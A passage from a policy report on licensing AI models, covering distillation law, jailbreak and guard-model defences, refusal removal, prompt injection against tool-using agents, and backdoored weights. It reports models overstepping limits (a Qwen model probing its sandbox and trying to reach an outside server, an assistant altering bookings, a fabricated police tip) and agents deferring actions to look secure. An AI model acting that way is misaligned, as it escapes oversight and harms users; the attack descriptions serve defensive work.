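American developers and officials often call unauthorised distillation theft, but no court has decided whether it is. Copyright is a weak basis for the claim. Tiwari (2026) explains in *Learning or Extraction?* that American copyright requires a human author, so a model's raw answers generally have no protection. The federal law against computer hacking is also a poor fit when the copier has a valid, paid account.

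The argument for theft therefore rests mainly on trade-secret law. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a company's rivals hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from its public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that using a bot to take so much of it could be improper. Legal Layer, in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, argues that the same reasoning could apply to distillation, where the weights would be the secret and the copier would use the answers to extract it. On this view, a copier that uses fake accounts and hides where its requests come from is acquiring the secret improperly.

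The other side's best argument is that distillation is reverse engineering, which American trade-secret law expressly allows. A company may buy a rival's product and study how it behaves, and a distiller does much the same with a model. Compulife's rivals rebuilt a database quote by quote, while a distiller only estimates how a model tends to respond. The distiller may have broken the provider's terms of service, but that would normally be a breach of contract. If such a breach were enough to make the copying theft, companies could use their terms to take away a right that Congress chose to protect.

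Legal Layer replies that the right to reverse engineer a product belongs to people who hold it free of restrictions, and that an API customer has agreed to conditions. EU law also allows reverse engineering unless a contract forbids it. But Tiwari points out that Compulife's rivals went beyond what a public website implicitly permits, while a paying API customer has express permission to send queries. A theft claim seems fairly strong against someone who used thousands of fake accounts, and much weaker against a company that paid in its own name and stayed within its limits.

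Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people have accused the same American developers of training on others' work without permission. These accusations make the developers' moral case against distillation harder to accept, but they don't settle whether distillation is lawful.

Two bills in Congress target distillation, but Tiwari says both cover only foreign adversaries and similar entities. Neither would help if one American company copied another's model. For now, contracts are the most dependable tool, but they bind only those who agreed to them. A developer's terms with a licensee do not bind the licensee's customers, so the licensee has to forbid distillation in its own terms of service. Even then, someone who buys the answers from one of those customers may not have broken any contract.

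## Preventing abuse through jailbreaks

A customer who wants to jailbreak a hosted chatbot can only send it messages, and the company that runs it can read those messages, block the answers and close the account. Someone who holds the weights can instead remove the model's refusals in private.

A licence should treat jailbreaks by a licensee's customers differently from the licensee's own removal of safeguards. It can require the licensee to work continually to resist the jailbreaks, and prohibit it from removing the safeguards.

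### Refusals the developer trained in

The cheapest defence is a model that already refuses well, since its training adds no delay or running cost. Models vary widely in how well they refuse. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares models' safety and security, attacked each model with a method that adapts its prompts to the target. Among models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 99 out of 100 (higher is better), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88, its smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 72, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 11. Some closed models also did badly, including Google's Gemini 3, which scored 20. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83 against direct jailbreaks, so a test that used only those would have hidden much of the difference.

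Hossain, Kowal and colleagues point out in *TamperBench* (2026) that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken refusals, so a licensee should repeat the jailbreak tests before putting a derivative into service.

Even a successful jailbreak may produce a poor answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. One reduced the model's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and the other reduced it to 32.3%. Since the loss varied so much, attackers can probably find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

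### Guard models on requests and answers

A guard model scores each request or answer by how likely it is to be harmful, and the licensee sets the threshold for blocking it. A lower threshold blocks more abuse but also more legitimate use.

Checking requests saves money because a blocked request never reaches the larger model. But some requests look harmless until the model starts to answer. A guard that reads only the answers can also miss harmful ones, because a customer can ask the model to use code words that make no sense without the question.

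To block jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic used a single guard that read each answer as the model wrote it, together with the conversation so far. People paid to attack the system found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against separate guards for requests and answers, about twice the rate. The single guard needed 50% more computing power than the separate guards.

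The researchers' final system used only 3.5% as much computing power as the separate guards. A quick check reuses numbers that the main model already calculates, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a slower guard. During a month's trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. Experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version, although this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

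A licensee that runs the weights can read the model's internal calculations, so it could build a quick check of this kind. It would also need training data and staff who know how to use that data. Most licensees would probably install a ready-made guard model instead.

### How open guard models perform

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models that anyone can download. The best overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, caught 82% of harmful prompts and misclassified about 9% of harmless ones. Its accuracy was 91% on prompts from public collections but only 33.8% on 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study. Meta's small Llama Guard 3 1B scored highest on the new prompts, at 51%, but misclassified more than a third of the harmless prompts.

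Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts, but cannot prove it. The new prompts may also have been unfairly hard. One of Young's examples is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking staff into giving access), which an honest employee might well ask. The study used only single messages in English, so it did not measure how well the guards work in long conversations.

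*GuardNet* (2026) found a more extreme drop in an open detector called protectai-v2, which got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data, but zero on 200 prompts it had not seen. The detector seems to have been designed mainly for prompt injection, which may explain part of the failure. A company that chose it for its perfect score would still have had almost no protection against the new prompts.

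Two of the guard models in Young's study sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses. A licensee can keep these answers from reaching customers by having its software accept only a fixed verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and treat anything else as a failed check.

These tests used prompts that did not change in response to the guard. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker full knowledge of each guard and let the attacker design prompts to get past it.

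| Guard | Harmful prompts caught, standard attack | Harmful prompts caught, attack aimed at the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| Lee and colleagues' own method | 100% | 48% |

The test used only 50 harmful prompts and one main model, but the drops are too large to be due to chance. It is also fair to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of an open guard, because they can download it and practise in private. They still need to know which guard the licensee runs. A licensee can make attacks harder by not announcing its choice, adjusting the guard on its own data, and combining it with a different one.

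Attackers without inside knowledge do less well against some guards. In *SelfGrader* (2026), an attacker who tried random changes and observed the guard's responses gained little against Llama Guard. Another adaptive attack got 93% of its prompts past Prompt Guard. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that Google's ShieldGemma 9B missed most of the prompts from two adaptive methods, while OpenAI's open gpt-oss-safeguard-20b judged between 84% and 100% of prompts correctly in each of nine sets of jailbreaks. The gpt-oss-safeguard-20b result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the model would do against someone who had practised on a copy.

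A duty to install a guard would therefore achieve little without some control over the guard's quality. A licensee could comply by installing a guard that catches almost nothing, and the published scores might not show this.

### Ten abusive requests in a million

Like detectors of copying, guards raise mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of them abusive. A guard that catches 95% of abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would flag about 1,000 harmless requests a day and about ten abusive ones.

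| Requests a day | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If a person spent five minutes on each, reviewing a day's flags would take 84 hours and require more than ten full-time staff. At the 9% error rate of Young's best guard, there would be about 90,000 false alarms a day. A real service might have fewer, since ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline questions than Young's test.

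Catching more of the abusive requests hardly changes this, because a guard that caught all ten would still raise 1,000 false alarms. To make even half of its flags correct, the guard would have to cut its false alarm rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000.

The licensee could pass flagged requests to a second guard. If that guard cleared 95% of the false alarms and confirmed 95% of the true alarms, about 50 false alarms and nine true ones would remain. This works only if the two guards make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their quick check and separate guard disagreed more often than two separate guards did, and that combining the check with the guard worked better.

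A wrongly blocked request may not matter much to a customer who can rephrase it, but wrong blocks matter more when the flagged requests all come from one profession. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology filter, which let it release the model weeks or months sooner. It then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules, with expert advice, to let through more legitimate biology. A licensee whose customers are mainly biologists would need to do that work before launch, or its customers would leave.

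### Checking accounts and patterns

A filter classifies a request by its text, but the same text can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. For example, a company may hire someone to break into its network to find weak points. Anthropic blocks most requests to Fable 5 for help with this kind of work, and says it will continue until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. A licensee with fewer customers could check a security firm's identity and contract, then relax the filter for that account. This check takes staff time, requires the firm to give up some privacy, and will not stop a criminal who has stolen the firm's password.

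Monitoring across conversations can catch someone who splits a forbidden project into innocent-looking questions over several days, but it requires the licensee to keep those conversations. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this has real drawbacks with customers. A hospital or law firm might refuse such terms, but it could keep the records itself if it runs the model for its own staff.

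Counting flags by account also makes suspension fairer. Suppose the million requests come from 20,000 customers who make 50 each. If the licensee suspended customers after a single flag, it would suspend almost 1,000 honest ones a day. If it waited for three flags in a day, it would suspend one about every two or three days, assuming false alarms occur at random. One abuser who made all ten abusive requests would almost certainly reach three flags, but ten abusers who made one request each would all avoid suspension.

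False alarms tend to cluster among certain customers. A toxicology lecturer preparing an exam, for example, might trigger the guard ten times in an afternoon. As with suspected copying, a person should therefore review the conversation before the licensee suspends the account, and the customer should be able to appeal.

### How quickly safeguards come off

None of these defences restrains someone running the weights privately. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested how hard it is to remove the refusals from open models. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the Financial Times used a free tool to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then responded to questions that the original had refused. The tool's creator said people had used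 it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

The test showed that the models would respond, but not that their answers were correct or useful to a criminal. Removing refusals from a small model doesn't add to its knowledge. But the download figures make it hard to argue that removing refusals takes rare skill. Google called the problem a known technical challenge for all open models and said that it tests its own models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment.

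Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with limited success so far. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five that researchers had hardened, against nine kinds of tampering. They counted a change only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Under at least one kind of tampering, every model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied with harmful requests.

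*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that, on models hardened by two leading methods, simple removal techniques raised the success rate of harmful requests from under 10% to between 16% and 96%. The paper's own remedy lowered that rate by only 10% to 20%. One hardening method held up noticeably better than the other, so hardening may still slow some people down.

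Another approach, called unlearning, trains a model to stop producing material on a chosen subject. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain that unlearning often fails after release because it suppresses the model's present answers but leaves the model easy to retrain on the same subject. Their method also weakens the parts of the model that would change most during retraining, and in their experiments it resisted retraining better than earlier methods. Outside tests will matter, since Hossain and colleagues note that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of retraining steps, but outside testers have found that the best defences withstand only several hundred.

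Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less that a jailbreak could expose. Casper and colleagues conclude that this filtering gives more lasting protection when it removes a whole scientific or engineering domain. For instance, filtering has reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. It works less well for narrow topics and for general habits such as refusing, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Nobody yet knows how well it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Kawin Ethayarajh, a professor at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that filtering could also leave a model with too little knowledge to recognize when someone was using it for harm.

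A licensee can leave a model's safeguards in place, though it can't filter data the developer has already used for training. A duty to preserve safeguards makes most sense for a company that serves the model to others. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, calls for obligations that extend along the supply chain to inference providers, the companies that run models for customers. Under such a rule, a provider could not offer the public an altered model without adding other safeguards.

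A licence should not ban weaker safeguards completely, because security researchers sometimes need a model that refuses less. Anthropic supplies one, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted organisations. A licence could let a licensee give approved staff a similarly altered model, as long as the licensee keeps it off its public service.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, particularly against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

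On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned off both models for everyone.

Anthropic said that the order gave no specific details of the national security concern, but that it understood the reason was a jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter itself gave a different reason. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The two explanations are compatible, since a jailbreak would make the model more useful to such users. But Lutnick's explanation means that the government may have wanted more than a better filter.

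Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. It reported that several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. It also said that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the argument is a good one, because if every leading model has narrow jailbreaks, finding one is weak evidence that a model is unusually dangerous.

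Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so harmless requests usually still get an answer. CAISI, a US government testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

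The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic must also inform the government of any malicious activity, and that the Commerce Department may bring back the restrictions if the company breaks its commitments.

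### A duty to fix known jailbreaks

The Fable 5 episode is a useful precedent for one part of a licensee's duty. Once someone has reported a jailbreak, the licensee can run it many times before and after a fix, then count how often it works and how many harmless requests the fix blocks. A licensor can check both numbers, but nobody can check a promise that a model is immune to jailbreaks. Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible" for any model, so a licence that demanded it, as NVIDIA's Sana terms in effect do, would put almost every licensee in breach from the first day.

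The 99% figure applies to one technique, and an attacker can vary the wording. The licensee should therefore test close variants too, including some that the people who built the fix have not seen. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts should trigger the account monitoring, which is a good reason to require both the fix and the monitoring.

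Licensees should fix more serious jailbreaks faster. Anthropic has a draft scale that rates jailbreaks used in cyberattacks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities that other tools don't, works on many kinds of task, takes little effort to use, or is easy to find. A jailbreak that reveals only what any public scanner can detect scores 0. The scale would need changes to cover poisons or fraud, but even a rough version would help a licensee decide whether to call in its engineers at night or wait for the next weekly update.

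Few licensees could train a new classifier in two weeks, as Anthropic did. Most could start with simpler measures, such as blocking the reported pattern, lowering the guard's threshold or turning off the affected feature. Where the licensor is better placed to build the lasting fix, as will often be the case, the licence could require the licensor to supply an updated guard and the licensee to install it by a deadline. Licensees would also have to report the jailbreaks they discover, since a technique that works on one company's copy may well work on all the others.

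Suspending the whole service, as happened with Fable 5, should be a last resort. A hospital that relies on a model for its records can't easily go without it for 18 days just because someone has found a narrow jailbreak. Suspension is easier to justify for a universal jailbreak that gives people dangerous help they couldn't get elsewhere.

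## Preventing unsafe tool calls

A jailbroken model can produce harmful text. If a company has connected it to an email or payment system, it can also send secrets to a stranger or move money. The most dependable protection is ordinary software around the model that blocks harmful actions, whatever led the model to propose them.

### From text to action

Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to pay a bill saved in a file. The model has already received a list of tools with a short description of each. It outputs text in a fixed format that names a tool, such as "read file", and gives its arguments, such as the file's name. The tool runs only after a program parses this text and checks that the assistant has permission for the call. The program then adds the result to the model's input. With the bill now in its input, the model proposes another call, perhaps a $400 payment to the supplier.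 The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

The danger may come from the user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a hypothetical assistant that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer permissions gets it to act for them. A jailbreak can get a model to carry out such a request when it would normally refuse.

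In a prompt injection attack, the attacker is someone other than the user. The bill could contain an instruction to pay a different account. The model receives the manager's request and the bill as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish instructions from data.

A model can also do harm by mistake. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had wanted a booking but had not explicitly approved the assistant's method.

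Someone may also have tampered with the model so that it makes a harmful call when its input contains a particular phrase. The program around the model can fail even if the model is sound. Check Point Research described a flaw in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The tool ran commands from a project's settings without asking the user and did not check them again after someone changed them.

### Why the licensee is usually best placed

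Developers can train models to resist injected instructions, which makes unsafe tool calls less likely but does not rule them out. Pillar Security reports that during a 2026 attack on software projects, Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, detected and refused an injection within 82 seconds. It was the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened. When an unsafe call does occur, limiting the damage is mostly up to the licensee, which usually chooses the tools, issues the credentials and decides which actions need approval.

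Licensees who buy a finished assistant have less control over it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the EU's AI Act divides duties among the company that supplies the model, the company that builds a system on it, and the organisation that uses the system. They argue that AI agents, which act with little supervision, widen the gaps in what each party knows about the others. The builder may know everything its email tool can do but not whose mailbox a customer has connected. The builder should therefore make it possible to restrict each tool, and whoever connects an account should set the restrictions.

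### Narrow credentials and checks on each call

An assistant needs a credential, such as a password or digital token, to use another system. The five countries' agencies advise companies to give it only the access its task requires and to use credentials that expire when the job is done. If someone steals a token that can read one folder for ten minutes, they can read only that folder, and only until the token expires.

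Their guidance also shows how access can build up, using a scenario in which a company gives a purchasing assistant broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the assistant uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the assistant. The logs look normal because the assistant is trusted. Checking permission on each call and removing access the assistant no longer needed would have made the attack much harder.

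An assistant that serves several people should normally act with the rights of whoever is asking. The employee in the firewall example could not have deleted the logs directly, so the assistant should not have been able to delete them for that employee.

The licensee should list the actions the assistant may take and block everything else. A list of forbidden actions is weaker because someone has to think of every danger in advance. But a list of permitted actions achieves little if it includes "run any command", because that tool can perform nearly any other action.

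Permitted tools still need checks on their arguments. The same tool may make a $400 payment to a regular supplier and a $40,000 payment to a new account. Ordinary code can require a known recipient and cap the amount of each payment, and a daily limit can stop someone from splitting a large payment into many small ones.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. They note that users could easily manipulate its decisions. A rule in the payment software against selling below cost would have applied no matter what the journalists told the model. But such rules wouldn't stop an assistant from paying the right supplier the right amount for goods that never arrived.

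### Isolating code

A model that writes and runs code can do almost anything its machine allows, so the code should run in a sandbox with few files and little or no network access. In October 2026, for example, the Canadian AI company Cohere asked Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports that the model instead examined the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the sandbox had no internet connection.

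Cohere, which sells competing models, could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers thought Alibaba had probably trained the model on practice tasks that routinely saved files to Alibaba's servers, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Critics also said Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour while investigating it. The behaviour seems more likely to be left over from training, but a licensee needs the same sandbox either way.

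Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At exactly one in 100,000, a company that tested 10,000 actions before launch would have about a 10% chance of seeing it. In a service that performs 10 million actions a week, it could happen about 100 times a week.

Many assistants do need the internet, for example to download software packages. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommended a strict list of permitted addresses and a monitored gateway for all traffic, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The list will not protect fully if it includes sites where anyone can post files. The licensee should therefore also keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox, as eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* recommends for coding assistants.

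### Asking a person first

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to make human intervention possible when an AI agent's action is irreversible or high-risk. Limiting approval to such actions is sensible, because people stop reading requests that arrive constantly. If an assistant makes 300 calls a day and each takes 20 seconds to review, reviewing them all takes 100 minutes. If only five of those calls need approval, a reviewer can examine each one carefully.

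The licensee can also make more actions reversible. It can hold outgoing email for five minutes, move files to a recycling bin instead of erasing them, or prepare payments as drafts. These changes often cost less than having someone approve every call.

The approval screen should show the recipient, amount or command taken directly from the call, because a summary by the model could repeat an attacker's lie. Approval should cover only that exact call, so any later change requires a new decision. In the flaw that Check Point described, Codex CLI did not require a new decision after such a change.

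The five countries' agencies say that system designers or operators, not the AI, should decide which actions need approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes an attack that supports this advice. Claude Code and Codex each have a mode that runs commands without asking for approval if the AI judges them safe. Researchers at the AI Now Institute got both tools to run malicious code in these modes by hiding instructions in a software library that the tools were reviewing.

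An intruder may also change the settings. In the 2026 campaign that Pillar Security studied, the attackers used a malicious add-on to start developers' coding assistants with the widest possible permissions and instruct the assistants to collect credentials. An employer should therefore set the maximum permissions centrally, where a program on an employee's laptop can't raise them.

### Logs and a stop switch

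A useful log records who made the request, which tool ran, what arguments it received, and what it returned. The agencies recommend keeping agents in an environment where they can't write to the logs, so that neither a mistaken model nor an attacker controlling it can hide what happened. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST also wants every agent to have its own identity. If five assistants share one account, the log can't show which of them sent an email.

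The systems an assistant acts on keep records too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company's co-founder, advises treating the agent's own account as a claim and checking it against those records. This works only if somebody does the checking. The article cites Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, which went undetected for 72 days.

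The licensee also needs a way to stop the assistant that doesn't depend on the model obeying, because an instruction to stop is just more text that the model may not follow. A proper stop switch ends the program, revokes its credentials and cancels any actions still waiting to run.

Rate limits give people time to use the switch. If a faulty assistant sends one email a second and an employee takes ten minutes to notice, it will have sent 600 emails, whereas a limit of 20 an hour would have held it to at most 20.

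### An email assistant reads a hostile message

Suppose a manager at a building firm asks an assistant to summarise the day's email and send the summary to a colleague, Priya. One message, from a stranger posing as a supplier, contains hidden instructions to find the firm's contracts, forward them to an outside address and delete the message. The model follows these instructions.

| What the model tries | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
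|---|---|---|
| Read the day's email | It can read every mailbox in the firm | It can read the manager's messages from that day |
| Find the contracts | The search returns five years of contracts | The search tool is unavailable |
| Forward messages to the stranger | The program sends them | The program blocks any recipient except Priya |
| Delete the hostile message | The evidence disappears | There is no delete tool, and the log shows the attempt |

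The injection fools the model in both cases, but with narrow permissions the contracts stay inside the firm. The manager loses some convenience, because the assistant can't answer a question about what the architect wrote in March until the manager gives it access to older messages.

The stranger can still put false information in the summary. If the hidden text says that a supplier has changed its bank details, the assistant may pass this on to Priya as fact, and she may pay the wrong account. No limit on the assistant's permissions prevents this, because the manager asked it to send Priya a summary. The firm should confirm new bank details by phone, as it should when they arrive by email.

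### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) goes further by separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. It builds on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program that fixes which tools to use and in what order. A second, quarantined model extracts information from the emails or web pages, but it can't call tools or change the plan.

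For the manager's request, the program would fetch the day's email, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the result to Priya. The hidden instruction to forward contracts would have no effect, because the program contains no step for forwarding anything.

The attacker can still influence the information that the second model extracts. To limit this, CaMeL labels each piece of information with its source and with who may read it, and checks those labels before every tool call. Suppose the manager had asked the assistant to send a contract to the address in the supplier's email. The attacker could change that address, but CaMeL's rules can block the transfer, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that an injection can only change a value the program stores, and can't send instructions back to the planner. The false bank details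 in Priya's summary are such a value, so they could still get through.

CaMeL also depends on someone writing the right rules. It works better for a request like "email the report to Priya" than for one like "do everything on my to-do list", because the plan for the second depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read.

### Security and usefulness in tests

Researchers often measure these defences with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack (workplace chat) tasks. According to *Render Before Reading* (2026), the attacker's instruction appears in the output of a tool that the agent uses during a legitimate task. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes, and the attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal. An agent can complete the user's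 task and achieve the attacker's goal in the same run, so high utility under attack doesn't prove that the agent was secure.

AgentDojo's standard attacks use fixed wording, which real attackers can change. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had another model rewrite each attack over six rounds. The attacker could see only which attempts worked, and didn't know what defence it faced. These are the results for four defences protecting OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

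| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier screens what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Language model removes suspicious instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier screens what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts calls to a plan, with a model checking for conflicts | 2.6% | 6.4% |

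The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time against Progent, which allows only tool calls that fit a policy based on the user's request. Even 7.7% is a lot when an attacker can send the same email to thousands of companies, so the licensee still needs to limit the damage from each successful attack.

PIGuard and ProtectAI cut utility by a quarter to a half on every model because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. Progent and ROPE reduced utility by at most seven percentage points. ROPE accepts a sensitive argument only if it can trace the value back to the user. Some of the AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

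Defences can do more harm than good on a model that already resists attacks. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, and adding DRIFT reduced that model's utility from 70.2% to 45.6%.

The evidence is mixed on how much CaMeL reduces utility. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss as comparatively modest, but Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced utility more than any other defence on four of their five main models, though it was also the most effective defence overall. All five were smaller, cheaper models, which may have been less able to write correct plans. Licensees often choose small models to save money, so they should measure the loss on their own tasks before adopting CaMeL.

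Requests are especially risky when they leave the action to outside text, such as a to-do list on a web page. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 43.3% of cases where the user specified the whole action, such as changing an address to a given street. A malicious instruction can look like an ordinary item on a to-do list, which makes it very hard for a filter to spot. Progent and DRIFT resist these attacks partly by allowing only tools that read information, so an agent using them couldn't do many of the jobs on the list.

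An agent can also score well on security tests by doing very little. *Render Before Reading* reports that no attacks succeeded in its trials of Claude Haiku 4.5 with the default instructions, but the model often put off financial actions when the request was vague. To test the defence properly, the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification. A company with a payments assistant might prefer the model's default behaviour.

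### Tampered models and what a signature proves

*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by the security company ProjectDiscovery, shows what can happen when the model itself is malicious, unlike the sound models attacked in AgentDojo. The company reported in October 2026 that it had fine-tuned Alibaba's small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to behave normally until it saw a secret phrase. In Codex CLI, the phrase triggered a tool call that sent a project's credentials to the researchers, and the work cost less than $50.

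The hidden behaviour appeared in all 50 tests that included the phrase. In 50 tests without it, the model always made the correct tool call, so a company that checked only ordinary tasks would have found nothing wrong. ProjectDiscovery's title mentions "abliterated" models, which have had their ability to refuse removed, because they are the most common reason people download altered weights without checking them. But any fine-tuned or merged model could hide the same kind of backdoor.

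A digital signature on a model file works much like an attestation from sealed hardware. The publisher signs a hash of the file with a private key, and the licensee's check fails if anyone has altered the file since. The check would catch a tampered copy of Qwen that someone passed off as Alibaba's original.

But a signature doesn't show that the signed model is safe. ProjectDiscovery could have signed its own backdoored model, and the signature would have been valid. A signature also can't reveal a fault that the original developer trained in, or a thief's use of the developer's private key. Testing has the opposite limit, according to Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance, which Help Net Security quotes: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is". A licensee needs to verify the signature, test the model's behavior, and decide whose signatures to trust.

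Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer's signature won't match the new file. The licensee should check the original's signature before fine-tuning, record the training data it used, and sign the new file with its own key. The data matters because an attacker may need to corrupt very little of it. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

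Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger is still difficult. An August study by Huang and colleagues was the first systematic attempt to do this for models that call tools, and Vaughan (2026) describes it as encouraging but incomplete. For now, it is safer to assume that a model from an unknown source may be malicious and to keep it away from credentials. In ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, the model would have had nothing to steal if it had run in a sandbox without secrets.

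Help Net Security notes that model files in the Pickle format can run hidden code as soon as someone loads them, even before the model runs. Licensees should use a format that stores only data, or open the file first on an isolated machine.

The software around the model also needs checking. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in a marketplace for users of the code editor Cursor. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension tried to give an attacker lasting access to developers' machines, and that at most 5,000 users were affected. Anthropic did not make the tampered version. Verifying the model's weights would not have prevented the attack, because it did not involve them.

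### Official guidance

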